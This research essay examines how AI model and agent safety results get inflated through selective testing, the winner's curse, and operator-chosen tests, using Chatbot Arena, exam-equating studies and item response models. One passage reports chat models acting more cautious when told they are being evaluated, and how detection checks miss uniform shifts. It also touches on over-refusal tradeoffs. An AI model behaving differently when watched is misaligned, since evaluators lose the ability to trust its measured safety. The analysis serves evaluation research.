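The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of general-purpose language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength $\pi$ and sets the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ at $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. Two models' scores can therefore be compared even if the models were never matched directly, as long as a chain of opponents connects them.

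*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants under code names and could withdraw any of them without a published score. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

To count the variants, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had trained it. They traced 64 private models to ten organisations. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard, while Google had ten. The method relies on models identifying themselves correctly. Meta's count may also be unusually high because the period covered its preparations for Llama 4. According to the abstract of the conference version of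 *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one provider tested 27 private variants and then released one model, which took second place.

The models also appeared at very different rates. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the start-up Reka's peaked at 3.3%. More votes make a score more precise, not higher, but they also give a company more of the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts drawn from the leaderboard, the copy trained without Arena data had a win rate of 23.5% against a fixed rival, and the copy whose training mix was 70% Arena data had a win rate of 49.9%. The second copy scored slightly lower than the first on a general knowledge test.

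The leaderboard had also nearly stopped sampling 205 of the 243 models without announcing it. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that leaves early is therefore tested on a different mix of prompts from one that stays. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues found that removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

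Another simulation estimated the benefit of private testing for a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. The size of the benefit is unclear because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Testing more variants should produce a larger gain, so the two figures can't describe the same set-up.

The researchers also tried private testing on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The reported margins of error imply noise of about 11 points in each score, so chance alone could easily produce a 17-point gap. Picking the higher-scoring of two identical copies would gain a company about 6 points on average. Two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with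 nine models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error and may partly reflect a real difference between the variants.

### The organisers' reply and the later rules

Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It pointed out that the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B had overlapping confidence intervals. It also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the training result doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard.

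The main disagreement was over the size of the advantage, which Arena put at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to what the table above predicts. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the noise is about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. With the 11 points of noise in the Aya-Vision-8B test, it would score about 25 points too high. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many votes each variant has received when the company chooses among them.

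*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the organisers, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that a benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is a fair point. If the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 11, the best measured score will on average be about 35 points above the variants' mean, with 27 of those points coming from real differences and 8 from luck.

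But "real" here means only that voters prefer the variant. In April 2025, the organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Such a version may keep its lead through any number of new votes without being better at anything else.

In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the organisers' first replies stressed that they published only the score of the model a company released. This didn't answer the complaint, since the company could choose which model to release based on its score. Willison wanted a footnote for each leading model giving the number of variants tested and all their scores.

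Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. In the rules dated 30 April 2026, in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena extended this to any model first tested anonymously, whose score is preliminary until it has "enough" fresh votes. The rules don't give a number. A company that wants a score at launch through early access on the site must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended.

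Arena hasn't adopted their most important recommendation, that every tested variant's score should stay public. Companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately. An undated version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

New votes remove the effect of luck, but only slowly if the old votes still count. An 11-point bias from 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes. Scoring the released model only on votes cast after its selection would remove the effect at once.

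### From capability rankings to safety

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, so none of this shows how often operators hide bad safety results. But the same arithmetic applies to safety tests, because it requires only noisy scores and someone free to choose among them.

Suppose an operator tries ten versions of a harness, all equally safe, and runs 200 tests on each. If the true failure rate is 5%, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 2.8%. Looking for the safest version is good practice, and may well make the product safer if the versions really differ. But the operator should then run new tests on the chosen version and publish those results instead of the ones that led to its selection. Chatbot Arena gets new tests automatically because visitors keep voting after a model's release, but an operator that tests its own agent has to decide to run them.

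According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which ranks agents on some safety-related signals, such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task. The data come from real user sessions, and Arena picks the model for each agent session at random, so operators don't choose the tasks.

### The winner's curse

A leaderboard can exaggerate its winner's score even if every company publishes everything, because the winner has the highest of many noisy scores. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, define the bias at a given rank as the average difference between the observed score and the true score of whichever model lands there. They estimate it with a bootstrap, a method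 that draws repeated samples from the data to imitate the noise:

1. Draw $m$ tasks at random, with replacement, from the benchmark's $N$ tasks, and keep all the models' results on each task together.
2. Rank the models on this sample, and record how far the winner's score in the sample exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, average the excess, and multiply it by $\sqrt{m/N}$, because a smaller sample is noisier than the full benchmark.
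4. Subtract the result from the published top score.

The samples have to be smaller than the benchmark because some models may be nearly tied. If two models are equally good, one will still score slightly higher on the full benchmark by chance, and samples of the usual size would reproduce some of that lead as if it were real. Smaller samples are noisy enough to outweigh it.

Across 14 benchmarks from five families, the correction to the top-ranked model's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and it exceeded one point on seven of them. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, two systems out of 173 shared the lead at 79.2%. The correction lowered this by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in the leading group, with no clear winner among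 them.

They checked the method by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. On average across benchmarks, the correction reduced the error in the top-ranked model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The bootstrap assumes a fixed list of models, so it can't correct for unpublished variants. If a leader on SWE-bench Verified were the best of ten equally good private variants, luck could have raised its score by as much as 2.8 points, or by about 1.5 if the variants' scores had a correlation of 0.7. The method also needs every model's result on every task, and published safety results for agents are seldom that complete. These benchmarks measure capability. With complete data on safety failures, the same method would raise the lowest failure rate instead of lowering the highest score.

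### What agent operators leave out

Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 agents in their index: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They also looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as guardrails and outside testing, and found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 fields. Information was missing for 66% of fields for business workflow agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat-based agents. Claude Code had information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had it in one each.

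When a field is empty, the operator may never have run the test, may have a good result that it never wrote up, or may be hiding a bad one. Only hiding a bad result is selective disclosure, but a buyer can't tell which of the three happened. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

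In a larger study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of detail in what developers publish about their models. They examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored each on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental cost, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed account. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

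Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies topic by topic, so an outside group that had never studied privacy would not appear under privacy, while a developer's report that left privacy out scored 0 for it. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, not the quality of the evaluation, and the study covers models rather than agents.

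Third parties can test a model for bias, but they usually can't find out how much energy its training used or how the company treated the people who labelled its data. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned this labour, and third parties rarely covered it.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that companies avoid reporting their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Others mentioned a lack of staff and good methods, and one said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Bad results are therefore one of several reasons for not reporting. The interviews don't show how common each reason is, and they were about evaluations of social impact, for which methods may be less developed than for tests of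 agents.

### Should buyers assume the worst?

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sellers can't gain by hiding bad news if buyers are suspicious enough. Their argument concerns products in general, but it applies easily to agents. Suppose every operator has run the same safety test, and failure rates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 10%. Operators with rates below 10% then gain by publishing. Buyers now know that the silent operators have rates between 10% and 20%, so they assume 15%, and operators below 15% publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst operator has nothing to gain by publishing.

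For this to work, operators must lose nothing by publishing, and buyers must be able to trust the published results. Buyers must also know when operators have unpublished results and be suspicious of their silence. None of these conditions holds reliably for AI agents. For example, publishing a test can reveal how to attack the agent, and published results can be hard to check. Reed and colleagues examined three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025 and found that none included an example question from its chemical and biological benchmarks or a full account of how the developer had elicited the model's best performance.

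Unravelling also stops early if buyers don't know who has run the test, as the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose a share $q$ of operators have run it, independently of how safe their agents are. A silent operator may then have a bad result or no result. Operators with results publish them only if their failure rate is below a threshold $t$, and the threshold settles where it equals the average rate among all silent agents:

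$$\frac{t}{20\%} = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-q}}{q}$$

| Share of operators that ran the test | Failure rate above which operators stay silent | Share of tested operators that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.7% | 41% |
| 90% | 15.2% | 24% |
| 100% | 20% | none |

If half the operators have run the test, buyers assume a failure rate of 11.7% for every agent without a published result. This is too high for the untested agents, which average 10%, and too low for those whose operators hid the results, which average almost 16%. Assuming the worst about every unpublished result would be more cautious, but it would treat an operator that couldn't afford a test like one that hid a terrible result.

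Operators disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index. This doesn't look like unravelling, in which sellers disclose their results because buyers would otherwise assume the worst. Perhaps few of these operators have results, publishing is costly, or buyers don't penalise silence. The index doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

The calculation also assumes a single test, which an operator has either run or not. But an operator may run ten tests and publish one good result, and buyers may not know that the other nine exist. A buyer who knew about all ten could be suspicious of the missing results, or at least allow for the 1.54 standard deviations that come from picking the best. Willison's proposed footnote would give readers the number of tests, and so would a public register where operators list tests before running them.

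If buyers penalise an operator only for withholding results they know exist, the operator can avoid the penalty by never running the test. An operator whose agent is probably bad is then better off not testing it than getting a result it would have to publish or be seen to hide. To remove that incentive, buyers would have to treat an untested agent at least as harshly as one with a known bad result.

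## Correcting for test difficulty with item response models

Reweighting the results of agents A and B to a common mix of tests worked because every test was correctly labeled easy or hard and each agent had taken some of both. Published safety results often don't meet one of these conditions. Exam boards have a similar problem when they write new questions every year. The US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME, 2025) gives the example of a 40-question test whose average score rises from 27 one year to 30 another year, with different questions each time. Without more information, nobody can tell whether the questions got easier, the students got better, or both.

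Item response models use the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of each question and the level of each test-taker together. Researchers have recently fitted them to chat models' answers to safety prompts. The case for extending them to agents whose operators choose the tests rests on argument rather than direct evidence.

### The two-parameter model

The usual version gives the probability that an agent behaves safely on a test as

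$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the agent's safety level, $b$ is the test's difficulty, and $a$ is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the test separates safer agents from less safe ones. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

An agent whose level equals the test's difficulty behaves safely half the time. If $a = 1$, an agent one unit above the difficulty behaves safely 73% of the time, and an agent one unit below does so 27% of the time. If $a = 2$, these figures become 88% and 12%. If $a$ is close to zero, every agent behaves safely about half the time, so the test is useless for comparing them.

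The formula is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of safe behaviour divided by the chance of failure:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a(\theta - b)$$

With $a = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model from Chatbot Arena, with the test in place of one of the two opponents.

### Anchor tests

An anchor test is one that several agents take, which puts their other results on a common scale. Suppose agent A takes only hard tests, agent B takes only easy ones, and both also take a set of anchor tests. Their failure rates are:

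| | Anchor tests | Hard tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10% | 20% | – |
| Agent B | 17% | – | 4% |

Assume that $a = 1$ throughout and that tests within a column are equally hard. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. On the anchor tests, A's log-odds of behaving safely are ln(90/10) = 2.20 and B's are ln(83/17) = 1.59. The anchors have the same difficulty for both agents, so it cancels, and A's safety level is 0.61 higher than B's.
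2. The scale has no natural zero, so set the anchors' difficulty to 0. Then $\theta_A$ = 2.20 and $\theta_B$ = 1.59.
3. A's log-odds on the hard tests are ln(80/20) = 1.39, so their difficulty is 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81. B's log-odds on the easy tests are ln(96/4) = 3.18, so their difficulty is 1.59 − 3.18 = −1.59.
4. On the hard tests, B's log-odds would be 1.59 − 0.81 = 0.78, a failure rate of about 31.5%. On the easy tests, A's would be 2.20 + 1.59 = 3.79, a failure rate of about 2.2%.

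In the original example, B's failure rate on hard tests was 30% and A's on easy tests was 2%, so the estimates based on the anchors are close to both missing figures. They are slightly off because they assume that A's lead in log-odds is the same on every test, when it is 0.71 on easy tests and 0.54 on hard ones.

With only two agents, the estimate of A's lead comes entirely from the anchor tests. If there are 100 anchors and each agent takes each one once, the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from −0.22 to 1.45, so B might be the safer agent. With 1,000 anchors, it runs from 0.35 to 0.88. Running another 10,000 hard tests on A would not narrow the interval. With more agents, the other tests can help, because a third agent that has taken both the hard and the easy tests provides another link between A and B.

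The anchors also have to be equally hard for both agents. They won't be if they have leaked into one agent's training data, or if the two operators count failures differently.

Even exam boards, which have far more test-takers, haven't agreed on the best way to use anchors. Cambridge Assessment's *The biggest equating study in the world ever* compares 69 techniques using data from 1,000 real exams, which the researchers split into pairs of shorter tests with shared anchor questions. The samples ranged from 50 to 2,000 candidates, while the AI Agent Index covers 30 agents.

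### Agents with no test in common

Without the anchors, we know only that A fails 20% of its tests and B fails 4% of its own. Two explanations fit these rates perfectly: either the two sets of tests are equally hard and B's safety level is 1.79 higher than A's, or A's tests are 2.40 units harder and A's level is 0.61 higher than B's.

If one group of agents takes only the tests in set X and another group takes only those in a separate set Y, the results can't determine how the two groups compare in safety, however many agents and tests there are. Adding the same number to the safety level of every agent in the second group and to the difficulty of every test in Y leaves each difference $\theta - b$, and therefore every predicted failure rate, unchanged.

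If two groups of agents took no tests in common, an analyst can link the groups only by making an assumption. The analyst could assume that the groups are equally safe on average, which is reasonable if agents were assigned to them at random, or that the two test sets are equally hard on average, which is reasonable if both were drawn at random from one pool. Neither assumption is reliable when operators choose the tests. Fitting software may still return an answer, because it commonly treats all agents' safety levels as coming from one bell curve centred on zero. The software then estimates that the two groups are about equally safe on average, even if they actually differ.

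### Safety benchmarks fitted to 192 models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe the largest study of this kind so far in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers from 192 chat models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in all, and fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately. Each chat model answered each prompt once, without tools.

The researchers then looked for common factors behind the eight sets of safety levels, using the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The third is less certain because one statistical criterion indicated only two factors.

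A high level on one of these factors isn't always good. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). An operator could raise its agent's level on the first two benchmarks by making it refuse more requests, harmful or not. So correcting for difficulty doesn't give a single safety level for each agent, and a buyer still has to decide which factors matter.

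Discrimination is hard to estimate even with this many models. The researchers split the models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and checked whether the 25 most discriminating prompts in one half were as discriminating in the other. On AdvBench, those prompts kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination, or 68% after a correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values. Anyone comparing a handful of agents would therefore have to take the tests' difficulty and discrimination from earlier results on other agents.

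When failures are rare, a single one can also noticeably change an agent's estimated safety level. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the same kind of model to six benchmarks. On one with 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 chat models behaved safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated safety levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A model that scored 95.7% (43 failures) and one that scored 99.9% (one failure) were almost five units apart, and one more failure would noticeably lower the better model's level. For an agent with no failures, the formula puts no upper limit on $\theta$, so the estimate depends on the bell curve that the analyst assumed.

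### When analysts can ignore how tests were chosen

According to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, an estimated safety level, unlike a raw pass rate, "remains on a common scale when different models answer different subsets of items". This holds for the subsets in their experiments, which the researchers or an algorithm picked, but not for every way of choosing tests.

*A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice* sets out two conditions, which Eric Bradlow and Neal Thomas derived for exams where students choose their questions. Write $R$ for the record of which questions each student answered, $Y_{obs}$ for the answers on record and $Y_{mis}$ for the answers that the students would have given to the other questions. The conditions are:

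$$f(R\mid Y_{obs},Y_{mis},\theta,b)=f(R\mid Y_{obs},\theta,b)$$

$$f(R\mid Y_{obs},\theta,b)=f(R\mid Y_{obs})$$

The first means that students can't tell which questions they would get right. The second means that, once the recorded answers are known, which questions students choose doesn't depend on their ability or the questions' difficulty. If both hold, the missingness is ignorable, and an analyst can fit the model to the recorded answers without modeling why the others are missing.

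When an operator gives its agent only hard tests, the model accounts for their difficulty if results from other agents have already established it. The correction fails when the operator chooses tests based on how its own agent in particular would do on them.

Suppose B's operator chooses which of the 100 anchor tests B takes and can roughly predict which 17 it would fail. If the operator skips half of those 17, B's failure rate on the remaining tests falls from 17% to 9.3%, slightly below A's 10%. Halving the number of failures halves B's odds of failing and raises its estimated safety level by ln 2, or 0.69, which is more than A's lead of 0.61.

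The results might contain no sign of this. If the operator skips half of the tests B would fail at every level of difficulty, and all the tests have $a = 1$, B's observed odds of failing halve on every kind of test. An agent that was actually 0.69 units safer would produce the same results.

An experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues shows a similar blind spot. The researchers told chat models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then ran a check for improbable patterns, such as failing easy prompts while passing hard ones. The check flagged 90% of the runs in which a model was extra cautious only in its weakest category of harm, but only 35% of those in which it was extra cautious throughout. The researchers had set the check to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

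A compulsory set of anchors would stop B's operator from doing this, at least when the analyst compares two agents on the anchors alone. If the analyst also used B's other tests, with difficulties known from other agents' results, the operator could still bias the comparison by choosing which of those tests B takes.

In forensic *black-box studies*, researchers give examiners pairs of samples, such as fingerprints, and ask whether both came from the same source. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, found that examiners who made a disproportionate number of errors also left a disproportionate number of comparisons unanswered. Researchers ignored the missing answers when they calculated error rates, so the rates that judges relied on were probably too low.

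### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test picks each question on the basis of the answers so far. In the procedure that Spagliardi and colleagues use, the computer starts with a safety level of 0 for the model under test, then repeats three steps:

1. Choose the unused prompt with the largest value of $a^2P(1-P)$, a quantity called Fisher information, at the current estimate of the safety level.
2. Give the model that prompt and score the answer.
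3. Update the estimate using all the answers so far.

The product $P(1-P)$ is largest when the model has an even chance of behaving safely. The computer therefore selects highly discriminating prompts for which that chance is close to even.

Two models can receive very different prompts, but the missingness is ignorable because the choice of prompts depends only on recorded answers and on difficulties that the researchers estimated beforehand. The same reasoning applies to the two identical agents above, whose first results sent one to hard tests and the other to easy ones. If analysts know how difficult both kinds of test are, they should estimate about the same safety level for both agents.

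A short adaptive test can still give an estimate that is too high or too low on average, as happened with the stopping rules above, but this error shrinks as the number of tests grows. Correcting for the choices of a human evaluator who reads a transcript before picking the next test is harder, because the transcript may contain signs of trouble that the record of passes and failures leaves out.

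Adaptive testing is meant to save money. Spagliardi and colleagues reproduced the full benchmarks' rankings with a rank correlation above 0.90 and at least 80% fewer prompts, on every benchmark where that accuracy was attainable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated scores on three benchmarks with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. But with 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

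### Students who choose their questions

Exams that let students choose their questions show whether people use private knowledge when they choose. To adjust the scores for differences in difficulty (called equating), an exam board needs to know how students would have done on the questions they skipped. Ordinary exam results don't contain this information, so the board has to make assumptions about it.

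Wang, Wainer and Thissen (1995), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, tested the assumption by obtaining the missing answers. They asked 213 American high-school students who had taken the Advanced Placement chemistry exam to choose among several multiple-choice questions, and then made them answer all of them (an earlier report, Wang 1993, describes the design). The researchers concluded that a test with free choice can be fair only when the choice "is unnecessary". Adjusting scores for difficulty is correct only if students would do equally well, after the adjustment, whichever questions they chose, and in that case the choice doesn't help them.

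Other students chose only moderately better than chance. *Choice Among Essay Topics* (Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang, 1996) compared history students' scores on the essay topic they preferred with their scores on another topic. On average, they scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on the preferred topic, so their choices gained them about a sixth of a standard deviation over choosing at random. But 32% of the students in American history and 29% in European history scored higher on the topic they had not preferred, compared with at most half if they had chosen at random. Some of these apparent mistakes may reflect noise in the marking.

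Operators may know much more than these students did, because an operator can run a test privately and see the result, while a student has to guess from the wording of a question. But an operator that picks tests because they are cheap or match its product may have no idea which ones its agent would fail. The exam studies show that choices can reflect private information, but they can't show how much an operator's choices reflect.

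A compulsory section only partly solves the problem. *The Optional Essay Problem and the Hypothesis of Equal Difficulty AP* (Allen, Holland and Thayer, 1993) studies exams in which everyone takes one test and then picks an essay topic. The compulsory test serves as an anchor for the students' general level, but it doesn't show whether those who chose an essay on the Civil War knew unusually much about it.

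*On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing* (Wainer and Thissen, 1994) concluded that an exam board can build choice into a test only if it also collects answers from an unselected sample of motivated students. It added that nobody can equate portfolios, in which students submit work of their own choosing, because each student may have taken a different test. Red-teaming, in which experts improvise attacks on one particular agent, has the same weakness, because nobody can estimate how hard the attacks were if no other agent faces them.

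### Modelling the choice itself

If the choice isn't ignorable, analysts can add a second equation for which results are missing. Exam researchers use the Mislevy–Wu model for questions that students leave blank, which *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* writes as

$$P(\text{answered}) = \sigma(\xi - \beta - \delta X)$$

Here $X$ is 1 if the student's answer is or would be correct and 0 otherwise, $\xi$ is the student's general tendency to answer, and $\beta$ depends on the question. If $\delta$ is zero, whether the student answers doesn't depend on whether the answer would be correct. If $\delta$ is negative, students are more likely to answer questions they would get right.

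Let $X$ be 1 if the agent would behave safely on a test and 0 if not, and let $\delta$ be the effect of $X$ on the log-odds that the operator skips the test. Suppose there are 100 equally hard tests, and the operator runs 60 and reports six failures, a rate of 10%. If $\delta = 0$, the agent would also fail about 10% of the 40 skipped tests. If $\delta = -1.39$, the odds that the operator runs a test are four times as high when the agent would pass it, so the agent would fail about 31% of the skipped tests and 18% of all 100. If $\delta = -10$, the operator runs practically every test the agent would pass, so the agent would fail practically all 40 skipped tests and about 46% of all 100.

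All three values of $\delta$ fit the 60 known results equally well. Software can sometimes estimate $\delta$, but only under further assumptions, for instance about the shape of the distribution of safety levels, and an evaluator can't confirm those assumptions without some of the missing results. The evaluator would learn far more from running a random sample of the 40 skipped tests than from fitting a more elaborate model to the other 60.

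### Whether difficulty is one number

The two-parameter model gives each test one difficulty, which applies to every agent. An agent can be safer or less safe overall, but it can't find a particular kind of test unusually hard. Statisticians call such a departure an interaction. With one added, the log-odds of safe behaviour become

$$a_j(\theta_i - b_j) + \gamma_{ij}$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the extra ease or trouble that agent $i$ has with test $j$. If these terms vary haphazardly from test to test, they tend to cancel over a large number of tests. They don't cancel if an agent has the same weakness on a whole benchmark, or under a particular harness.

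Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment with swapped prompts and scorers shows signs of both shared and uneven changes in difficulty. When they changed the scorer but kept the prompts, the standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate had a median of 15.5 percentage points across models. When they changed the prompts but kept the scorer, it was 9.9 points. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive.

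Difficulty estimates can account for these movements if they affect all models alike, because an analyst can treat the same prompt with a strict scorer and with a lenient one as two tests, each with its own difficulty. But the order of the models changed too. Even without the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, the ranks of seven of the 13 models had standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places. If all tests discriminate in the same direction and these changes aren't just noise, differences in difficulty can't explain them.

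Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. The average correlation between their rankings of the models was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy, so a privacy test from one benchmark would make a poor anchor for privacy tests from another.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found larger interactions between models and harnesses. The study scored 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks, testing each model directly and inside three harnesses. One harness, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of acceptable answers was 16.8 percentage points lower with map-reduce than without it. Llama 4's rate was 18.8 points higher with map-reduce on the same questions.

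Suppose an analyst had seen only Opus's results with map-reduce. The reasonable conclusion would be that map-reduce makes the benchmark harder, and that Llama 4 would lose about 17 points as well. This prediction would be wrong by about 36 points. An analyst who had seen only Llama 4's results would make the opposite mistake about Opus. (Map-reduce often removed the answer options before passing on a multiple-choice question, so it may have changed what the benchmark measured as well as how the models behaved.)

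Gringras also estimated how much of the variance in models' average results came from models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. This interaction accounted for about 58.8% of what Gringras calls the total random variance. In a separate breakdown of all 60,112 answers, it accounted for only 1.9%, while the choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1%. The interaction's share is smaller there partly because the second breakdown includes the large variation between individual answers. The first breakdown must also leave out how hard each benchmark is for all models alike, since otherwise the interaction couldn't have such a large share. The first is more relevant for comparing models, because a benchmark that is equally hard for all of them doesn't change their order.

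The generalizability coefficient estimates how well an overall score reflects lasting differences between models, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Gringras estimated it at 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The calculation used only five models, so it can't establish whether a combined safety score is nearly worthless or quite good. If the estimate is right, even using 12 benchmarks and eight harnesses would raise the coefficient only to about 0.5.

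Giving each agent a separate safety level for each factor would account for some of these interactions. Each factor would then need its own anchors, but not necessarily many. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-prompt test for each of their three factors, and the tests ranked new models in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks (rank correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89). If every operator ran those 75 prompts, analysts could link chat models on all three factors. Agents would need equivalent tests that involve tools, and an operator could train its agent on any fixed set that became public.

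### How few results overlap

Estimating an interaction requires results from many agents on the same tests, and public results are sparse. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 188 language models on 316 benchmarks, most of them tests of capability. They found only 4,493 of the 59,408 possible scores (7.6%), or about 24 per model. If those scores were scattered at random, two models would share fewer than two benchmarks on average.

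Developers tend to report the same popular benchmarks, so the missing scores aren't scattered at random. Well-known models have more benchmarks in common, while the others have very few. Dropping the models and benchmarks with the fewest scores left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with only 23.3% of the possible scores available. When two models do have scores on the same benchmark, those scores may come from different harnesses, which can change a result by more than five points.

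Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimated the missing scores with a method related to item response models, which describes each model by two numbers instead of one. To test it, they hid some of the published scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points. That is accurate enough to decide whether a capability benchmark is worth running, but not to reliably detect the 2-point difference between agents A and B on easy tests.

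The check also used only published scores. If developers tend to skip benchmarks on which their models would do badly, the method could accurately predict published scores that were held out and still overestimate the missing ones.

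## Reweighting results by the chance that a test was given

An item response model corrects a comparison by estimating how hard each test is. An analyst can instead estimate how likely each agent was to be given each test, and give more weight to results from tests the agent was unlikely to get. Medical researchers use this method to compare treatments that doctors chose for their patients, and a few researchers have tried it on language models. The argument for using it on safety tests that operators choose is by analogy.

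### The propensity score

Let $X$ be a test's recorded features, such as its length, its tools and the harm it looks for. Let $Z$ be 1 if agent A takes the test and 0 if agent B does. The propensity score is the probability that a test with given features goes to A:

$$e(x)=P(Z=1\mid X=x)$$

The statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced the score in 1983 and proved that it balances the features:

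$$X \perp Z \mid e(X)$$

Among tests with the same score, the ones that went to A and the ones that went to B have the same mix of recorded features, apart from chance. Suppose long coding tests and short email tests both have a 30% chance of going to A. Then A gets 30% of each and B gets 70% of each, so the ratio of coding tests to email tests is the same for both agents. This holds in general because tests with a score of 30% have a 30% chance of going to A whatever their other recorded features are, so those features give no further information about which agent took the test.

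Comparing tests with the same propensity score takes much less data than comparing tests with identical features. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 kinds of test, and most kinds would have few runs or none. Rosenbaum and Rubin showed that if comparing tests with identical features would remove the confounding, comparing tests with identical scores does too. The analyst still has to estimate the score, usually with a regression that predicts which agent took each test.

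Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, state three assumptions for using such methods on language models. For safety tests they amount to this:

- Ignorability: the recorded features include every reason for the assignment that also predicts failure. If B's operator avoids tests involving passwords because its agent leaks them, the records must show which tests involve passwords.
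- Support, or overlap: every kind of test had some chance of going to each agent.
- Stable unit treatment value: the result of one run doesn't depend on who took the others. The test must also mean the same thing whichever agent takes it, so a "hard" test can't allow A's attackers twenty attempts and B's only one.

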